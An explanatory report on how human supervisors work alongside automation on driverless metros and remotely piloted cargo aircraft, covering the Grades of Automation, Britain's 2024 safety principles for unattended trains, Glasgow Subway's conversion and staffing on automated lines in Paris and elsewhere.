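# Driverless trains and cargo aircraft: what human supervisors do when automation runs the vehicle

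## What automation takes over and what it leaves to people

A driverless train is started, driven and stopped by a computer, with nobody at the front controls. Metro lines around the world use them. Cargo aircraft with nobody on board are newer, and their builders are still testing them and seeking approval to fly them commercially. People still do much of the work in both cases. Control room staff decide when a stopped train may move again, someone has to fetch the train if it cannot move, and a pilot on the ground is responsible for the flight. Their work depends first on which tasks the designers automated.

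### The Grades of Automation

Railways describe the division of work on a scale from 0 to 4, the Grades of Automation (GoA). *Railway applications* (2009), the International Electrotechnical Commission's safety standard for driverless metros (EN 62267 in Europe), sets out the scale function by function. A grade depends on how staff and the technical system share responsibility, so it describes how a line runs rather than how capable its trains are. London's Docklands Light Railway runs at roughly GoA3, although its trains could run at GoA4, according to *Goal-setting Principles for Railway Health and Safety* (2024), guidance from Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road.

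| Function | GoA0 | GoA1 | GoA2 | GoA3 | GoA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe route | Staff (system controls points) | System | System | System | System |
| Safe distance between trains | Staff | System | System | System | System |
| Safe speed | Staff | Staff, partly supervised by system | System | System | System |
| Acceleration and braking | Staff | Staff | System | System | System |
| Avoiding obstacles and people on the track | Staff | Staff | Staff | System | System |
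| Doors, gaps at the platform, safe departure | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff or system | System |
| Putting trains in and out of service, watching their condition | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System |
| Detecting and handling emergencies | Staff | Staff | Staff | Staff | System and/or control-centre staff |

"Staff" here means that staff are responsible. They may still use a device to do the job.

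At GoA0 the driver runs the train by eye, although the system may set the points, the movable rails that send a train one way or the other. At GoA1 the signalling system finds a safe route, keeps trains apart and checks the driver's speed. The driver stops driving at GoA2. The system accelerates and brakes, while a person in the front cab watches the track, sees to safe departures and deals with whatever goes wrong. (The Office of Rail and Road's reprint of the table gives GoA2 acceleration and braking to staff. That looks like a copying error, because IEC's own table and its written definition both give them to the system.)

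At GoA3 nobody has to watch the track from the front of the train, but a member of staff still travels on board to put the train in and out of service, handle emergencies and, on some lines, work the doors. GoA4 trains need no staff on board.

The IEC defines unattended operation as operation in which the technical system is responsible for every function, but the last box of the table lets control-centre staff handle emergencies, either with the system or instead of it. The table is probably the better guide to real railways. A recent review, *Railroads as Cyber-Physical Systems* (Athar, Kamal and colleagues, 2026), simplifies that box to "System", so its readers would not learn that a GoA4 line may depend on people.

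IEC wrote the standard for lines that no other kind of traffic shares, and left out intercity and mainline services. Its scale also omits GoA2.5, a Japanese category in which the train drives itself and a person without a driver's licence sits at the front to make emergency stops and guide evacuations. IEC still kept a grades table in the latest edition of a companion standard on control systems, *Railway applications* (2025), and none of the significant changes it lists there concerns the grades.

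### Who does the remaining work

An attendant travels on an automated train but does not normally drive it. *Automated Metros* (Klemenz and Norrenbrock, 2014) describes a guard who has no fixed place at the front, may look after passengers, and is trained to drive by hand during disruption. A controller oversees many trains at once from a control centre and authorises or stops their movements.

A remote train operator drives or commands a single train from somewhere else, usually after its automation has failed. *Remote control desk in Industry 4.0 for train driver* (2024), a paper on a French remote-driving project, describes a typical case in which a GoA4 train, perhaps with passengers aboard, has stopped where it can no longer drive itself and someone has to bring it in. The remote train operator might work in the same building as a controller, who manages a line through its signalling,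 but the operator needs to see the track in front of one particular train.

An on-board pilot flies the aircraft or supervises the autopilot from the cockpit, and a remote pilot does the same from the ground. *Frequently used terms*, published by the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), the United Nations agency for civil aviation, defines a remote pilot as a person with duties essential to the operation of the aircraft, who works the flight controls "as appropriate". That phrase allows for an aircraft that flies itself most of the time. One remote pilot is in command and is responsible for the safe conduct of the flight. This is the main difference from a remote train operator, who may have nothing to do with a train until it breaks down.

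The remote pilot works at a remote pilot station, which is connected to the aircraft by a data link. ICAO uses the word "handover" for passing control from one such station to another. People also use it for passing control between automation and a person, and an operation may need both kinds. *Paving the way for safe and efficient remotely piloted aircraft systems*, an article in ICAO's magazine Uniting Aviation, reports that ICAO's international operating standards for remotely piloted aircraft apply only from 26 November 2026.

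People in these roles do three kinds of work. They monitor for problems, authorise the machine to proceed, and take over its job. A single incident can require all three within a few minutes. For example, an alarm shows that a train has stopped for an obstacle. The controller checks the cameras and permits the train to restart, a decision that British guidance calls for a competent person to make. If the train then fails to move, somebody must drive it.

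Monitoring, authorising and taking over go wrong in different ways. People who monitor miss things. People who authorise can be alert and unhurried and still say yes when they shouldn't, because the information on their screen is out of date. People who take over may fully understand the fault but be badly out of practice.

### The safety case, and the person inside it

Regulators and operators in both industries use a document called a safety case to argue that an operation is safe enough. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case* defines it as "a structured argument, supported by a body of evidence", that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. The environment matters because a good case for a metro in sealed tunnels proves little about the same train on an open line. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) traces the practice to three British industrial disasters: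 the Windscale reactor fire of 1957, the Flixborough factory explosion of 1974 and the Piper Alpha oil platform fire of 1988.

The consultancy Adelard builds its safety cases from claims, arguments and evidence. Here is an invented example for a GoA4 metro, with an added line for what the argument assumes about a person.

- Claim: if a fire starts on a train, its passengers will reach a place of safety within ten minutes.
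- Argument: a smoke detector raises an alarm, a controller checks the carriage camera and sends the train on to the next station, and staff there lead the passengers out.
- Evidence: detector tests, camera fault records, running times between stations and twelve timed drills.
- Assumption about a person: the controller looks at the right picture and acts within one minute, at any hour and whatever else is happening.

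Suppose, with made-up numbers, that the equipment works 999 times in 1,000, the controller acts in time 19 times in 20, and the two fail independently. The chain then fails about 5.1% of the time. Making the equipment ten times more reliable would lower that only to 5.0%, while halving the controller's misses would lower it to 2.6%. The drills are also weak evidence of how reliably controllers respond, because a controller who misses one alarm in 20 would still have a 54% chance of passing all twelve, and controllers on a drill often know that something is coming.

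Many safety cases compare a new way of operating with the one it replaces, rather than with a fixed level of safety. The new way must be at least as safe, a test known as an equivalent level of safety. The Office of Rail and Road applies this test to unattended trains, and IEC lists a French version whose name means "globally at least equivalent".

### Why watching a reliable machine is hard

The assumption about the controller is harder to satisfy than it looks. Bainbridge (1983), a psychologist at University College London, gave the classic explanation in *Ironies of Automation*. Bainbridge argued that designers who think people are unreliable automate as much as possible and leave the operator with the tasks they can't automate. The operator then has two jobs, watching the automation and stepping in when it fails, and automation makes both harder. Bainbridge was writing about process plants,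 with some examples from aircraft cockpits, and based the argument on other people's studies, not a new experiment.

Physical skills, especially fine timing, fade without use, so a formerly expert operator who has spent years monitoring may overshoot when taking over and make the process oscillate. Taking over also requires more skill than normal operation, because something has already gone wrong. Operators who only monitor can also lose track of what the process is doing, which researchers now call the out-of-the-loop problem. Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come in fifteen to thirty minutes before their turn at the controls to get a feel for the plant, but an emergency leaves no time for this. Supervisors of automation that rarely fails become worse at predicting what it will do and struggle to find the cause when it does fail, according to *Distinct oculomotor signatures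 for task disengagement and reduction in vigilance*.

The first people to supervise an automated plant had usually run it by hand, but Bainbridge pointed out that their successors would not have the skills gained from doing so.

Bainbridge argued that even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a display where very little happens. Alarms can take over the monitoring, but then somebody has to notice when an alarm is broken. Making the operator write down readings does not help much, since people can copy numbers without taking them in. Good automatic control can also hide a fault by correcting for it until it no longer can.

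The half-hour figure dates back to 1943, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth set out to learn why British radar operators were missing German submarines. He had people watch a clock hand for two hours and report its occasional double jumps. Hemmerich, Luna and colleagues (2025) recount in *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* that detection fell steeply in the first 30 minutes and more slowly after that. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on performance reduced or eliminated the decline. Klein and Feltmate (2025) report in *The vigilance decrement*, a history of the field, that urging people to pay attention had no effect.

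Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek (2026), in *Advances in vigilance research*, still count the finding among the most robust in cognitive psychology, and they name automated transit networks among the places where it matters. Researchers still disagree about its cause. Watchers may get worse at telling a signal from the background, they may see it but want more certainty before they report it, or they may stop attending for a while. Hemmerich and colleagues cite recent studies that favour the second and third explanations. If those are right, a railway has reason to review both its screens and how it treats staff who raise false alarms.

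Watching a clock hand in a laboratory is very different from working in a control room. Klein and Feltmate reproduce curves from experiments with about 30 signals an hour, but serious faults on a working railway are far rarer, and controllers do more than watch one dial. Still, lapses in attention also occur in real work. *Vigilance decrements in air traffic control as an aviation safety risk*, a review, reports that attention failures turn up consistently in accident and incident records, and describes lower alertness in quiet periods and slower responses when automation handles the routine tasks.

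GoA2 is the most demanding grade of train automation for the person watching. The driver has little to do but must still spot a person on the track. *Multisensor Measurement of Train Driver Mental Fatigue* (Bosch, Kruschka and colleagues, 2026) cites an earlier study in which GoA2 brought a lower workload than GoA3 but more fatigue. More automation does not always make the remaining job worse, since GoA3 removes the task of watching the track altogether. The paper also reviews the old remedy, a pedal or button that the driver must keep operating to prove alertness. Drivers learn to operate it automatically and keep doing so correctly while their attention drops.

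Researchers looking for a better way to detect driver fatigue fitted sensors to 14 professional drivers in a simulator and six on a real train. They recorded a drive before and after an hour-long memory task meant to tire the drivers. Heart rate variability and breathing rate changed as expected in both settings, but brain activity, skin conductance, blinking and reaction measures showed no clear pattern. The samples are small, and an hour of hard memory work may not produce the same fatigue as an hour of watching empty track, so a reliable fatigue alarm for drivers is still some way off.

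Bainbridge mainly recommended practice, either through a short period of manual control in every shift or in a simulator. Neither prepares operators for unforeseen faults, so training has to teach general strategies. Operators of the best automation may need the most training, because they get the least practice on the job. Others have since applied the argument well beyond plants and cockpits, and *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) applies it to people who oversee AI agents.

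### A train can stop and an aircraft cannot

How much this matters depends on how long a person has to respond, which differs between trains and aircraft. Railway engineers design equipment so that a fault leads to a safe state, such as a stopped train or a red signal. A controller who has lost track of events can then look at the cameras, telephone someone and think. Bainbridge recommended automatic shutdown wherever shutting down is simple and cheap, and gave an aircraft in flight as an example of a process that a person or a machine must stabilise instead.

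Stopping a train has its own dangers. Passengers may wait a long time between stations, and some may open the doors and climb down onto the track. If the train is on fire, stopping in a tunnel may be the wrong thing to do. Klemenz and Norrenbrock acknowledge that with no staff aboard, passengers in a serious accident have to get themselves out and rely on the control centre for information. They conclude that a driver or attendant adds nothing to the safety of the technical system but could make passengers significantly safer. Attackers can also force trains to stop. Athar and colleagues report that attackers did this in Poland in 2023 by sending radio stop commands that the railway's equipment could not authenticate.

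A stopped train eventually has to move again, so somebody must drive it from an onboard console, drive it remotely or push it with another train. They may have to do this without the automation that normally keeps trains apart.

Unlike a train, an aircraft has to keep flying until it lands, even if the remote pilot loses the data link, so its designers must decide in advance what it will do on its own. Bainbridge sorted failures by how much time they leave for a response. If there are several minutes, a person can work out what is happening. If there is less time, the person needs responses practised on a realistic simulator until they are automatic. If there are only seconds, the machine must respond reliably by itself. Bainbridge advised against building the machine if no one can make it do so and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

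## Britain's 2024 safety principles for trains with no staff on board

When a train runs with no staff on board, a controller takes over much of what staff on the train would have done in an emergency. Britain's rail regulator, the Office of Rail and Road (ORR), set out that work in detail in its safety principles of July 2024. Britain had little experience with such trains. When the ORR opened a consultation on the principles in January 2022, the country's unattended trains were mainly airport shuttles at Heathrow, Gatwick and Stansted.

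The principles are guidance that supplements ORR's more general *Principles for health and safety on the railway* (2017), which inspectors may cite as good practice when they enforce the law.

### At least as good as a driver

The Office of Rail and Road applies the test of an equivalent level of safety to the automation as a whole, which must do "at least as good" a job as human drivers, signallers and controllers. It also applies the test to functions that equipment takes over from a person. A system could pass the first test and fail the second. For example, one that ends speeding altogether but takes five minutes longer to get passengers out of a smoky carriage might be safer overall but worse at evacuation. The regulator rules out that trade by requiring an evacuation plan to work at least as well as having staff on board. For other functions, an operator could argue for either reading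 of the test.

Before introducing GoA2 or higher, a railway must assess the risks under the rail safety regulations of 2006 and the general workplace regulations of 1999. For each function in the table, the assessors work out how far a driver, an attendant or the system alone performs it. The regulator lists three key standards for GoA4. The two parts of EN 50126 cover specifying and demonstrating reliability, availability, maintainability and safety, and EN 50129 covers safety-related electronic signalling. The regulator lists no standard for control-room work and sets no limit on how many trains or alarms one controller may handle.

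### What reaches the controller

A controller cannot walk through the train, so they rely on alarms, images and voice communication. A train must automatically report any safety-critical fault it detects in itself, and the controller decides whether to stop it immediately or take it out of service at the next opportunity. Passengers can also raise an alarm, and the response depends on where the train is.

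| Where the train is when a passenger raises the alarm | What the train does | What the controller does |
|---|---|---|
| Not yet at the platform where the alarm sounded | Enters slowly enough for its obstacle detector to stop it | Sees the platform camera |
| Standing at a platform | Stays there | Resets or overrides the alarm |
| Leaving, but still partly in the platform | Stops, even if it comes to rest outside | Resets or overrides the alarm |
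| Between stations | Keeps running and alerts the controller | Directs it to stop at the next suitable point or station |

The Office of Rail and Road's 2022 draft proposed that if an emergency alarm went off between stations, the train should continue to the next station and stop there by itself. The final version leaves that decision to the controller, who might know, for example, that the next station is on fire. If the controller missed the alarm, the train would presumably wait at its next scheduled stop, because no unattended train may leave a platform with an emergency alarm outstanding.

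Every emergency alarm must automatically bring up the relevant camera picture on the controller's screen. The draft had required this only for fires. RSSB, the rail industry's safety body, said in a response published by ORR that live pictures from the train seemed essential. Automatic pictures make a controller much more likely to look at the right carriage, but they do not ensure that the controller acts in time.

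Controllers must be able to speak to every carriage, and passengers must be able to call them from every carriage, including from wheelchair spaces. The train monitors this link and raises an emergency alarm if it fails in any carriage. If traction power is lost, the link must keep working for as long as the operator's worst foreseeable incident might last. RSSB asked about controllers' communication skills, but the final principles do not cover them.

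Controllers also receive alerts about derailments, slippery rails and doors opened without permission. They may have to stop other trains nearby after a derailment or when a door is open. ASLEF, the train drivers' union, worried about the pressure on control staff, who would have to respond to incidents, drive trains remotely and assess problems across the network. If a passenger forced a door open, staff could easily have to do several of these tasks at once.

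### Resetting a train after an alarm

Once an obstacle detector has stopped a train, only an authorised and competent person may let it continue, and only after recording the suspected cause, how it was resolved, and that it is safe to go on. The same rule applies after someone has opened a door without permission or a door has failed to close after a set number of attempts. To send a train past a fire, the person must record the suspected cause, that the fire poses no risk to the train, and that it is safe to continue past the fire or through the smoke.

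The record makes the controller commit to a reason, which an investigator can check later. In the draft, the Office of Rail and Road wanted a record that the source of an obstacle alarm was "known and resolved". Under the final rule, the controller need only suspect the cause, but must now describe the remedy. The new wording is more practical because, as RSSB had pointed out, a quick look does not always reveal why a door has failed. However, it is hard for a controller who only suspects a cause to be sure of having resolved it.

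ASLEF wanted an authorised person to physically inspect the problem when a detector stops a train at a platform, because cameras have faults and blind spots. It also asked where that person would be when a train stops elsewhere. The regulator did not specify a location. It also removed a draft requirement for someone to board the train after an unauthorised door opening, so an operator's rules could allow a controller to clear the train from a desk.

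False alarms could make the log a poor guide to whether controllers look before restarting trains. RSSB reviewers warned that trackside detectors often react to harmless things such as pigeons. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a line has 500 detector stops a year and only one involves a real danger. A controller who restarts every train without looking would be right 499 times, and their log would look much like a careful colleague's. The operator would learn more about whether controllers look by planting a test obstacle than by reading the log.

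### A train stopped between stations

Imagine an unattended train with 80 people aboard, halfway between two underground stations, when its detector picks up something on the rails.

1. **The train brakes by itself.** Nobody decides this. The detector should look further ahead as the train goes faster, so that braking starts early enough.
2. **A controller finds out.** The regulator explicitly requires a control-room alarm for an obstacle at a platform, but not for one between stations. Nor does it require a picture of the track ahead at this point. An operator would need to provide both, because cameras inside the carriages show only the passengers.
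3. **The controller talks to the passengers** and tells them why they have stopped.
4. **Someone works out what the object is.** The controller may see on a forward camera that a plastic sheet has blown clear, or may have to send staff. If there is good reason to suspect a person on the track, the train may not continue unattended. Trains must also normally stop running automatically near any staff who go onto the track.
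5. **An authorised person records the cause, the remedy and that it is safe to continue,** then permits the restart. The operator decides whether this is the controller or somebody else.
6. **The signalling system authorises movement, and the train confirms that it is safe to move.** It then sets off.
7. **If the train does not confirm this** within a time limit set by the operator, it counts as failed and the recovery plan begins.

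The authorised person can hold the train back but cannot override its checks to make it move in unattended mode. The draft did not include the time limit. ASLEF had noticed that the draft did not cover a train that has permission to go but does not move.

The detector may be the weakest part of this sequence. In 2022, RSSB reviewers knew of no on-board equipment that could detect an obstacle ahead. The systems they knew of applied the emergency brake after the train had hit something, when it might already be derailing. Another comment was that the driver of an ordinary train could not meet the draft's detection requirements either. The Office of Rail and Road now asks for forward detection where safety requires it and "so far as is reasonably practicable", so an operator may be able to argue for a limited detector on a well-sealed line.

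### Getting the passengers out and the train back

An operator must have an evacuation plan with timings for every part of the line. The plan should avoid keeping people on a stopped train for "extended periods of time", but the regulator does not define this in minutes. In 2024 The Herald reported that passengers on a stopped Glasgow Subway train waited about 30 minutes before staff led them through the tunnel. Glasgow's trains still had drivers, so a plan for unattended trains that took half an hour could arguably be acceptable.

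People may not wait that long. RSSB reviewers feared that passengers with nobody on board to reassure them would panic and get out by themselves. If they do, the train must stay put, the railway must cut the electrical supply, and controllers may have to stop other trains.

After a breakdown, the operator can use a "limp home" mode, if the train has one that still works, or make the track safe for staff to reach it. Once the passengers are off, the regulator allows three ways to recover the train:

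- A competent person drives it from a console on board, with a view of the track ahead and a speed limit.
- A remote train operator drives it from the control room, also with a clear view ahead and a speed limit.
- Another train recovers it. That train's driver gets information about the path ahead from the failed train's cameras or from an assistant at its front.

The regulator sets no speed limit for the recovery train, although its driver may have to rely on someone else's description of the track. Trains have collided during recovery work in Kuala Lumpur and in Australia's Pilbara, so operators have good reason to set a limit themselves. RSSB also pointed out that staff would seldom drive by sight from the on-board console, so they would need to keep up both the skill and their knowledge of the route.

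Unlike the draft, the final principles require passengers to leave the train before it is recovered. They may therefore have to walk through a tunnel even when someone could have driven them slowly to a platform. RSSB wanted evacuations to take place at stations whenever reasonably practicable. The regulator does not explain how it weighed the danger of keeping passengers on a train under improvised control against the danger of sending them into a dark tunnel.

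### The jobs nobody gave the driver

Drivers also protect the railway in ways that no function table captures. The Office of Rail and Road gives several examples and expects operators to find replacements that work at least as well:

- noticing defects in the track
- noticing other infrastructure failures
- noticing severe weather
- responding to people's behaviour when there are no staff on the train

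The principles suggest sensors on trains, or cameras at critical places. A camera may monitor a flood-prone cutting better than a driver who passes every ten minutes. But a fixed camera does not replace a driver's ability to feel rough track anywhere on the line.

The driver of the first train each morning also checks the line by travelling along it. In the draft, the regulator wanted a train without passengers to cover the whole line before each day's unattended service, unless trains ran around the clock. The final principles require this only after a break of more than 24 hours, or on a section that has been closed for maintenance. An operator must still be satisfied at all times that the line is safe, but on an ordinary morning the first train could be an unattended one carrying passengers.

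### Proving the comparison

An operator needs to know how good drivers are to show that a new system is at least as good. Accident records show drivers' mistakes but rarely the accidents they prevented, for example by sounding the horn to make a trespasser step back. Some measurements of drivers' performance exist, notably from Japan, but the regulator cites none and gives no baseline figure.

Running unattended trains and counting accidents would take too long to show that they are as safe as trains with drivers. Suppose that, with drivers, a certain kind of serious injury happens once in every 50 million passenger journeys. If injuries occur independently at a constant rate λ per journey, the chance of seeing none in n journeys is e^(−λn). To be 95% confident that unattended trains are no worse, the operator would need about 150 million journeys without such an injury. Glasgow Subway carries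 around 13 million passengers a year, according to Scottish News' *Major changes passengers will notice on Glasgow Subway from this week*, so reaching that total would take more than eleven years.

The case for opening a line must therefore rest on equipment tests, drills and experience elsewhere. ASLEF sensibly asked the regulator to keep watching unattended lines abroad and to update the principles when something goes wrong on them.

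The Office of Rail and Road deliberately set goals and let operators decide how to meet them. This flexibility is useful because an airport shuttle and a Victorian tunnel need different evacuation plans. But it also means that operators choose most of the numbers that determine whether controllers can cope, including how many controllers are on duty and how long staff may take to reach a stopped train.

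The regulator now checks those choices less directly than it once did. *Second post implementation review of the ROGS* explains that the 2006 rail safety regulations replaced the statutory technical approval of new vehicles and infrastructure with a proportionate system of safety verification. Operators still need a safety certificate or authorisation that the regulator has approved, according to ORR's *Our Health and Safety policy, strategy and statutory work*.

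That makes the quality of operators' own evidence very important. Hines, the regulator's chief inspector, found in *Chief Inspector's review*, part of the annual report for 2025 to 2026, that assurance too often shows that arrangements exist on paper, with limited evidence that they work in practice. Hines was writing about Britain's railways generally. On an unattended line, the missing evidence could be how quickly a tired controller answers an alarm late at night.

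### Glasgow Subway

Glasgow is likely to be the first British metro to apply the principles in full. Strathclyde Partnership for Transport (SPT), which runs the Subway, is converting its 1896 circular line to unattended operation. The start date has slipped more than once. Carluke Gazette's *New Glasgow subway trains will run with no staff on board* gave it as 2025, and McNamee (2025), in *The major UK city that will get driverless subway trains in 2026*, expected 2026. SPT now plans to start in 2027, according to STV News' *Subway to shut for four Sundays over summer for driverless train trials*.

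Much of the equipment is in place. The new trains entered service in December 2023, and the Subway reopened on 31 August 2026 after moving to its new control centre. But only three of the 15 stations had platform screen doors by then, and SPT must fit them at the other 12 before it can run trains unattended.

SPT closed the line on four Sundays in July and August for testing, including a simulated full service without passengers. Richard Robinson, SPT's director of transport operations, said in SPT's *Subway Sunday closures* (2026) that it had to test staff as well as systems in every possible operational scenario. These tests come closer than a written procedure to the practical evidence Hines wants, though they have the usual weakness of a drill.

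SPT has also promised later trains on Fridays and Saturdays and a much longer Sunday service, but only once unattended operation begins. It still has to settle the staffing. STV News' *Glasgow Subway opening hours to increase after plans approved* reported that SPT was in "significant, ongoing discussions" with the trade union in March 2026.

The published plan is for trains that need no staff on board. Robinson was more cautious in The Blantyre Telegraph's *Driverless Subway Trains coming to Glasgow* (2025), saying that "some staff presence within the system" might be required even after the trains can run unattended. That could mean people at stations or attendants on trains. Attendants would make it much easier for SPT to show that it can evacuate a train as well as it does now, because someone would already be in the tunnel with the passengers.

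## Who still works on driverless metros, and what they do

Glasgow has not yet decided where its staff will work once the trains can run without them, but many other cities have already had to choose. The International Association of Public Transport (UITP), which represents transport operators and authorities, counted 80 GoA4 lines in 48 cities at the end of 2020, up from 62 lines three years earlier. The 80 lines covered more than 1,350 kilometres, or 8% of the world's metro network. The total has almost certainly grown since then. *Métro automatique* (2026), a brochure from the Paris metro operator RATP, mentions about 30 tenders for automatic metros worldwide that are open or will open within three years.

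In France, 14 of the 31 metro lines are GoA4, and they carried 43% of metro trips in 2024, according to *Rapport annuel 2024 sur le parc, le trafic et les événements d'exploitation* (Fasquel, 2025), a report for the French metro safety regulator STRMTG.

### Paris put drivers in the control room

Paris line 14 opened without drivers in 1998. RATP offered drivers from its other lines promotion to supervisory jobs in the control room. *Les vertus silencieuses du management de la ligne 14* (Dunant and Berthier, 2008), a record of a talk by the line's director, describes a team of three. An experienced principal supervisor is responsible for the whole line, and two junior supervisors, both former drivers, assist. The supervisors also manage the station staff. Everyone on a shift, including maintenance workers, starts with a briefing at Gare de Lyon. In 2008 the line employed about 290 people.

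During testing, the engineers had trouble getting the trains to run smoothly. Dunant said that the former drivers solved most of the problems within days of arriving in the control room. Dunant was a manager recalling events from ten years earlier, but the account fits Bainbridge's argument that the first people to supervise automation benefit from having done the job by hand. RATP seconded staff to line 14 from the rest of the network for roughly two to six years, so new supervisors could still have experience driving trains. Fewer staff will have that experience as RATP converts more lines.

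Line 1 was a harder case because it already had about 250 drivers. RATP converted it in 2011 and 2012 without closing it, and for a time ran automatic trains among trains with drivers. The trade magazine Rail Engineer reports that drivers had three main options: move to another line, stay until the conversion was complete and then retire, or retrain for a more senior job in the control centre or the stations.

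Midway through the conversion, RATP had added 42 supervisors and 16 line assistants to the staff who respond to incidents, according to a RATP presentation, Île-de-France Mobilités' *Comité ligne 1* (2012). New supervisors trained for 144 days and experienced ones for 111. By then, 95% of the line's remaining drivers had only recently qualified, so most of the original drivers had presumably moved on.

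Three supervisors run the line 1 control room, according to ITS International, another trade magazine. A fourth employee answers passengers' questions and coordinates with the rest of the metro during incidents. They have 32 screens for 600 cameras. If each screen shows one picture, they can see about one camera in 19 at a time, so they depend on the system to show the right one. When a passenger sets off an alarm, the picture from that carriage comes up automatically.

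Filling three seats on every shift might take 15 to 20 of the 42 supervisors. The others probably worked along the line and in stations, since RATP planned to copy line 14's organisation.

When supervisors on line 1 were in doubt, their standing instruction was to cut power to the line, which makes the trains brake. They then lifted the safety locks one at a time, following a written procedure. This protects against hasty decisions, but it can leave several trains stopped in the tunnel with passengers aboard.

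Someone may have to go to a stopped train to recover it or help its passengers. RATP stationed mobile teams every four or five stations to do this, so the nearest team was usually within about two stations. Rail Engineer describes these teams as a short-term measure and gives no time limit for reaching a train.

Passengers also limit how long staff can take to reach a stopped train. According to STRMTG's *Étude sur les évacuations des métros automatiques* (2025), once a train has stood in a tunnel for more than 10 or 15 minutes, someone may panic or feel faint and pull the handle that unlocks the doors. If the train has fully left the station, the regulator treats the evacuation as irreversible once the handle is pulled. A team that arrives after 20 minutes may find people already walking along the track.

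### Nuremberg, Copenhagen and Docklands

Nuremberg retrained its drivers as service staff. According to *Automation Myth #1*, they advise passengers, keep watch in the stations, and go to the train when the automation has a problem. This gives them useful work between breakdowns but no driving practice, which they need separately if they are to move a failed train.

Copenhagen's metro has run unattended since it opened in 2002, so it had no drivers to redeploy and nobody for the control room who had driven the line by hand. A new line in a city without an older metro lacks this manual experience from the start, whereas Bainbridge expected the problem to appear only when the first generation of supervisors retired.

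London's Docklands Light Railway has an attendant on every train who closes the doors. Because the attendant is already on board, they can talk to passengers as soon as a train stops. But the railway can't run without attendants. Strikes in November 2023 and September 2025 shut it down completely, according to *What is GoA?* (clondoner92, 2026), a post on a personal blog about London transport.

### Attendants on trains that can run without them

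Community of Metros, a benchmarking group based at Imperial College London, found that some metros put an attendant on every train of a line that could run unattended. The group calls this "Attended GoA4". This arrangement doesn't fit the standard grades, which are defined as if staff are on an automated train only when the train needs them.

The main reason it gives is customer service. A later Community of Metros study, from 2016, adds that metros may put staff on board after a new line's testing period to respond quickly while the service is still unstable and to help passengers who are new to it.

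In principle, an Attended GoA4 line could keep running during an attendants' strike, while Docklands could not, but this depends on the line's safety case. If the operator's evacuation times assume an attendant is on board, the attendant is necessary for safety even though the train can drive itself and close its own doors.

The benchmarking group also sorted metros' staffing models into types and linked each type to a staffing level. Its public summary does not list the types or name the metros, so outsiders cannot check how common attendants are.

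### How many staff automation saves

The best-known estimate of the staff savings comes from Cohen, Barron and colleagues (2015), in *Impacts of Unattended Train Operations on Productivity and Efficiency in Metropolitan Railways*. They surveyed and interviewed members of the Community of Metros and its sister group, Nova, and analysed data from 23 lines. They concluded that unattended operation could reduce staff numbers by 30% to 70%.

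The effect on the wage bill depends on what the remaining staff earn. If a metro cuts its staff by a share *s* and raises average pay by a share *p*, the new wage bill is (1 − *s*)(1 + *p*) times the old one. If average pay rises by 20%, the bill falls by 16% with 30% fewer staff and by 64% with 70% fewer. With a 30% staff cut, the low end of the range, a pay rise of about 43% would cancel the saving. Higher pay is a realistic possibility, since Paris promoted its drivers to supervisors.

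Seven metros told Cohen and colleagues that lines for unattended trains cost more to build than conventional ones. Two metros had estimated the return on that investment at 10% to 15% a year. These estimates may not be typical, because there are only two and metros that expected a poor return may never have built such a line.

UITP's *The Benefits of Full Metro Automation* (2019) estimates that full automation can cut total operating costs by as much as 15% to 30%. UITP also points out that a metro can use the money it saves on drivers to employ other staff who look after passengers. Doing so reduces the overall saving.

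Staffing is hard to compare fairly between lines. A long line with frequent trains needs more people than a short one, so the benchmarking group compared staff numbers with the number of stations and trains in service. But automatic lines often run shorter trains more often, which makes their staffing look leaner per train than per passenger. According to Fasquel's figures, France's GoA4 lines ran 53% of the metro's train-kilometres but carried only 43% of its trips, partly because many of them use small trains. That is about a third fewer trips per train-kilometre than on the country's other metro lines. An automatic line with the same number of staff per train as a conventional one could therefore have about 50% more staff per passenger.

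### Reliability, new equipment and platform doors

UITP reports that fully automated lines usually achieve 99.1% to 99.9% availability. Cohen and colleagues wrote more cautiously that the "limited available data" suggested automated lines were more reliable. On Line 14 of the Paris metro, 99.8% of passengers got trains at the promised intervals in 2008, but Dunant added that this was barely better than the metro as a whole.

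More recently, *Will the Paris metro be more punctual in 2024?* (Rizhlaine, 2025) reports that lines 3, 6, 7, 8 and 13 had particular difficulties in 2024. All five have drivers, but they also have old equipment, which might well have caused the problems. Fasquel's list of future projects includes new trains for lines 3, 7, 8 and 13 and new control equipment for line 6. New trains might have fixed the problems even with drivers.

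New equipment can also fail badly. Line b in Rennes, a GoA4 line that opened in 2022, closed for more than five months of 2024 after an incident in January. By comparison, a line with 99.1% availability loses the equivalent of about three days a year.

Platform doors also make the comparison harder. UITP says 87% of the stations built on automated lines in the decade before its report have them, and it credits them with preventing disruption. Fasquel counted 4,280 deliberate track intrusions in France in 2024 on lines without platform doors and 79 on lines with them. The lines with doors carried at least a quarter of all trips, so passenger numbers cannot explain a difference this large. A metro can have platform doors and keep its drivers, as London's Jubilee line does.

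Lyon has two GoA4 lines without platform doors. Comparing them with similar lines that have drivers would help separate the effect of automation from that of platform doors, but Fasquel's breakdown by grade combines them with the other automatic lines. Comparing line 1 before and after its conversion would not help much either, because RATP replaced the trains, signalling and platform edges in the same project. Fasquel warns that French lines differ so much in trains, platforms and equipment that ranking networks by safety would be meaningless.

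Among metros with rubber tyres, which brake more sharply than those with steel wheels, passengers fell over less often on trains without drivers. This comparison holds the type of wheel constant and supports UITP's claim that automation gives a smoother ride. However, France's small automatic trains, known as VAL, had far fewer falls than its other driverless trains, so their design or typical load may explain some of the difference.

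Fasquel also tracks how often staff have to drive a driverless train by hand, which has risen significantly since 2020. The report suggests this is because old control systems are wearing out and new ones have early faults. A metro therefore can't assume that it will need fewer people who can drive as its automation matures.

The 2016 benchmarking study found that unattended lines were generally more reliable, but that their incidents could be harder to manage because control room staff had to solve them from a distance. UITP, which is much keener on automation, also says that metros need well-trained staff to deal with complicated problems during rare, major system failures.

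### What drivers did besides driving

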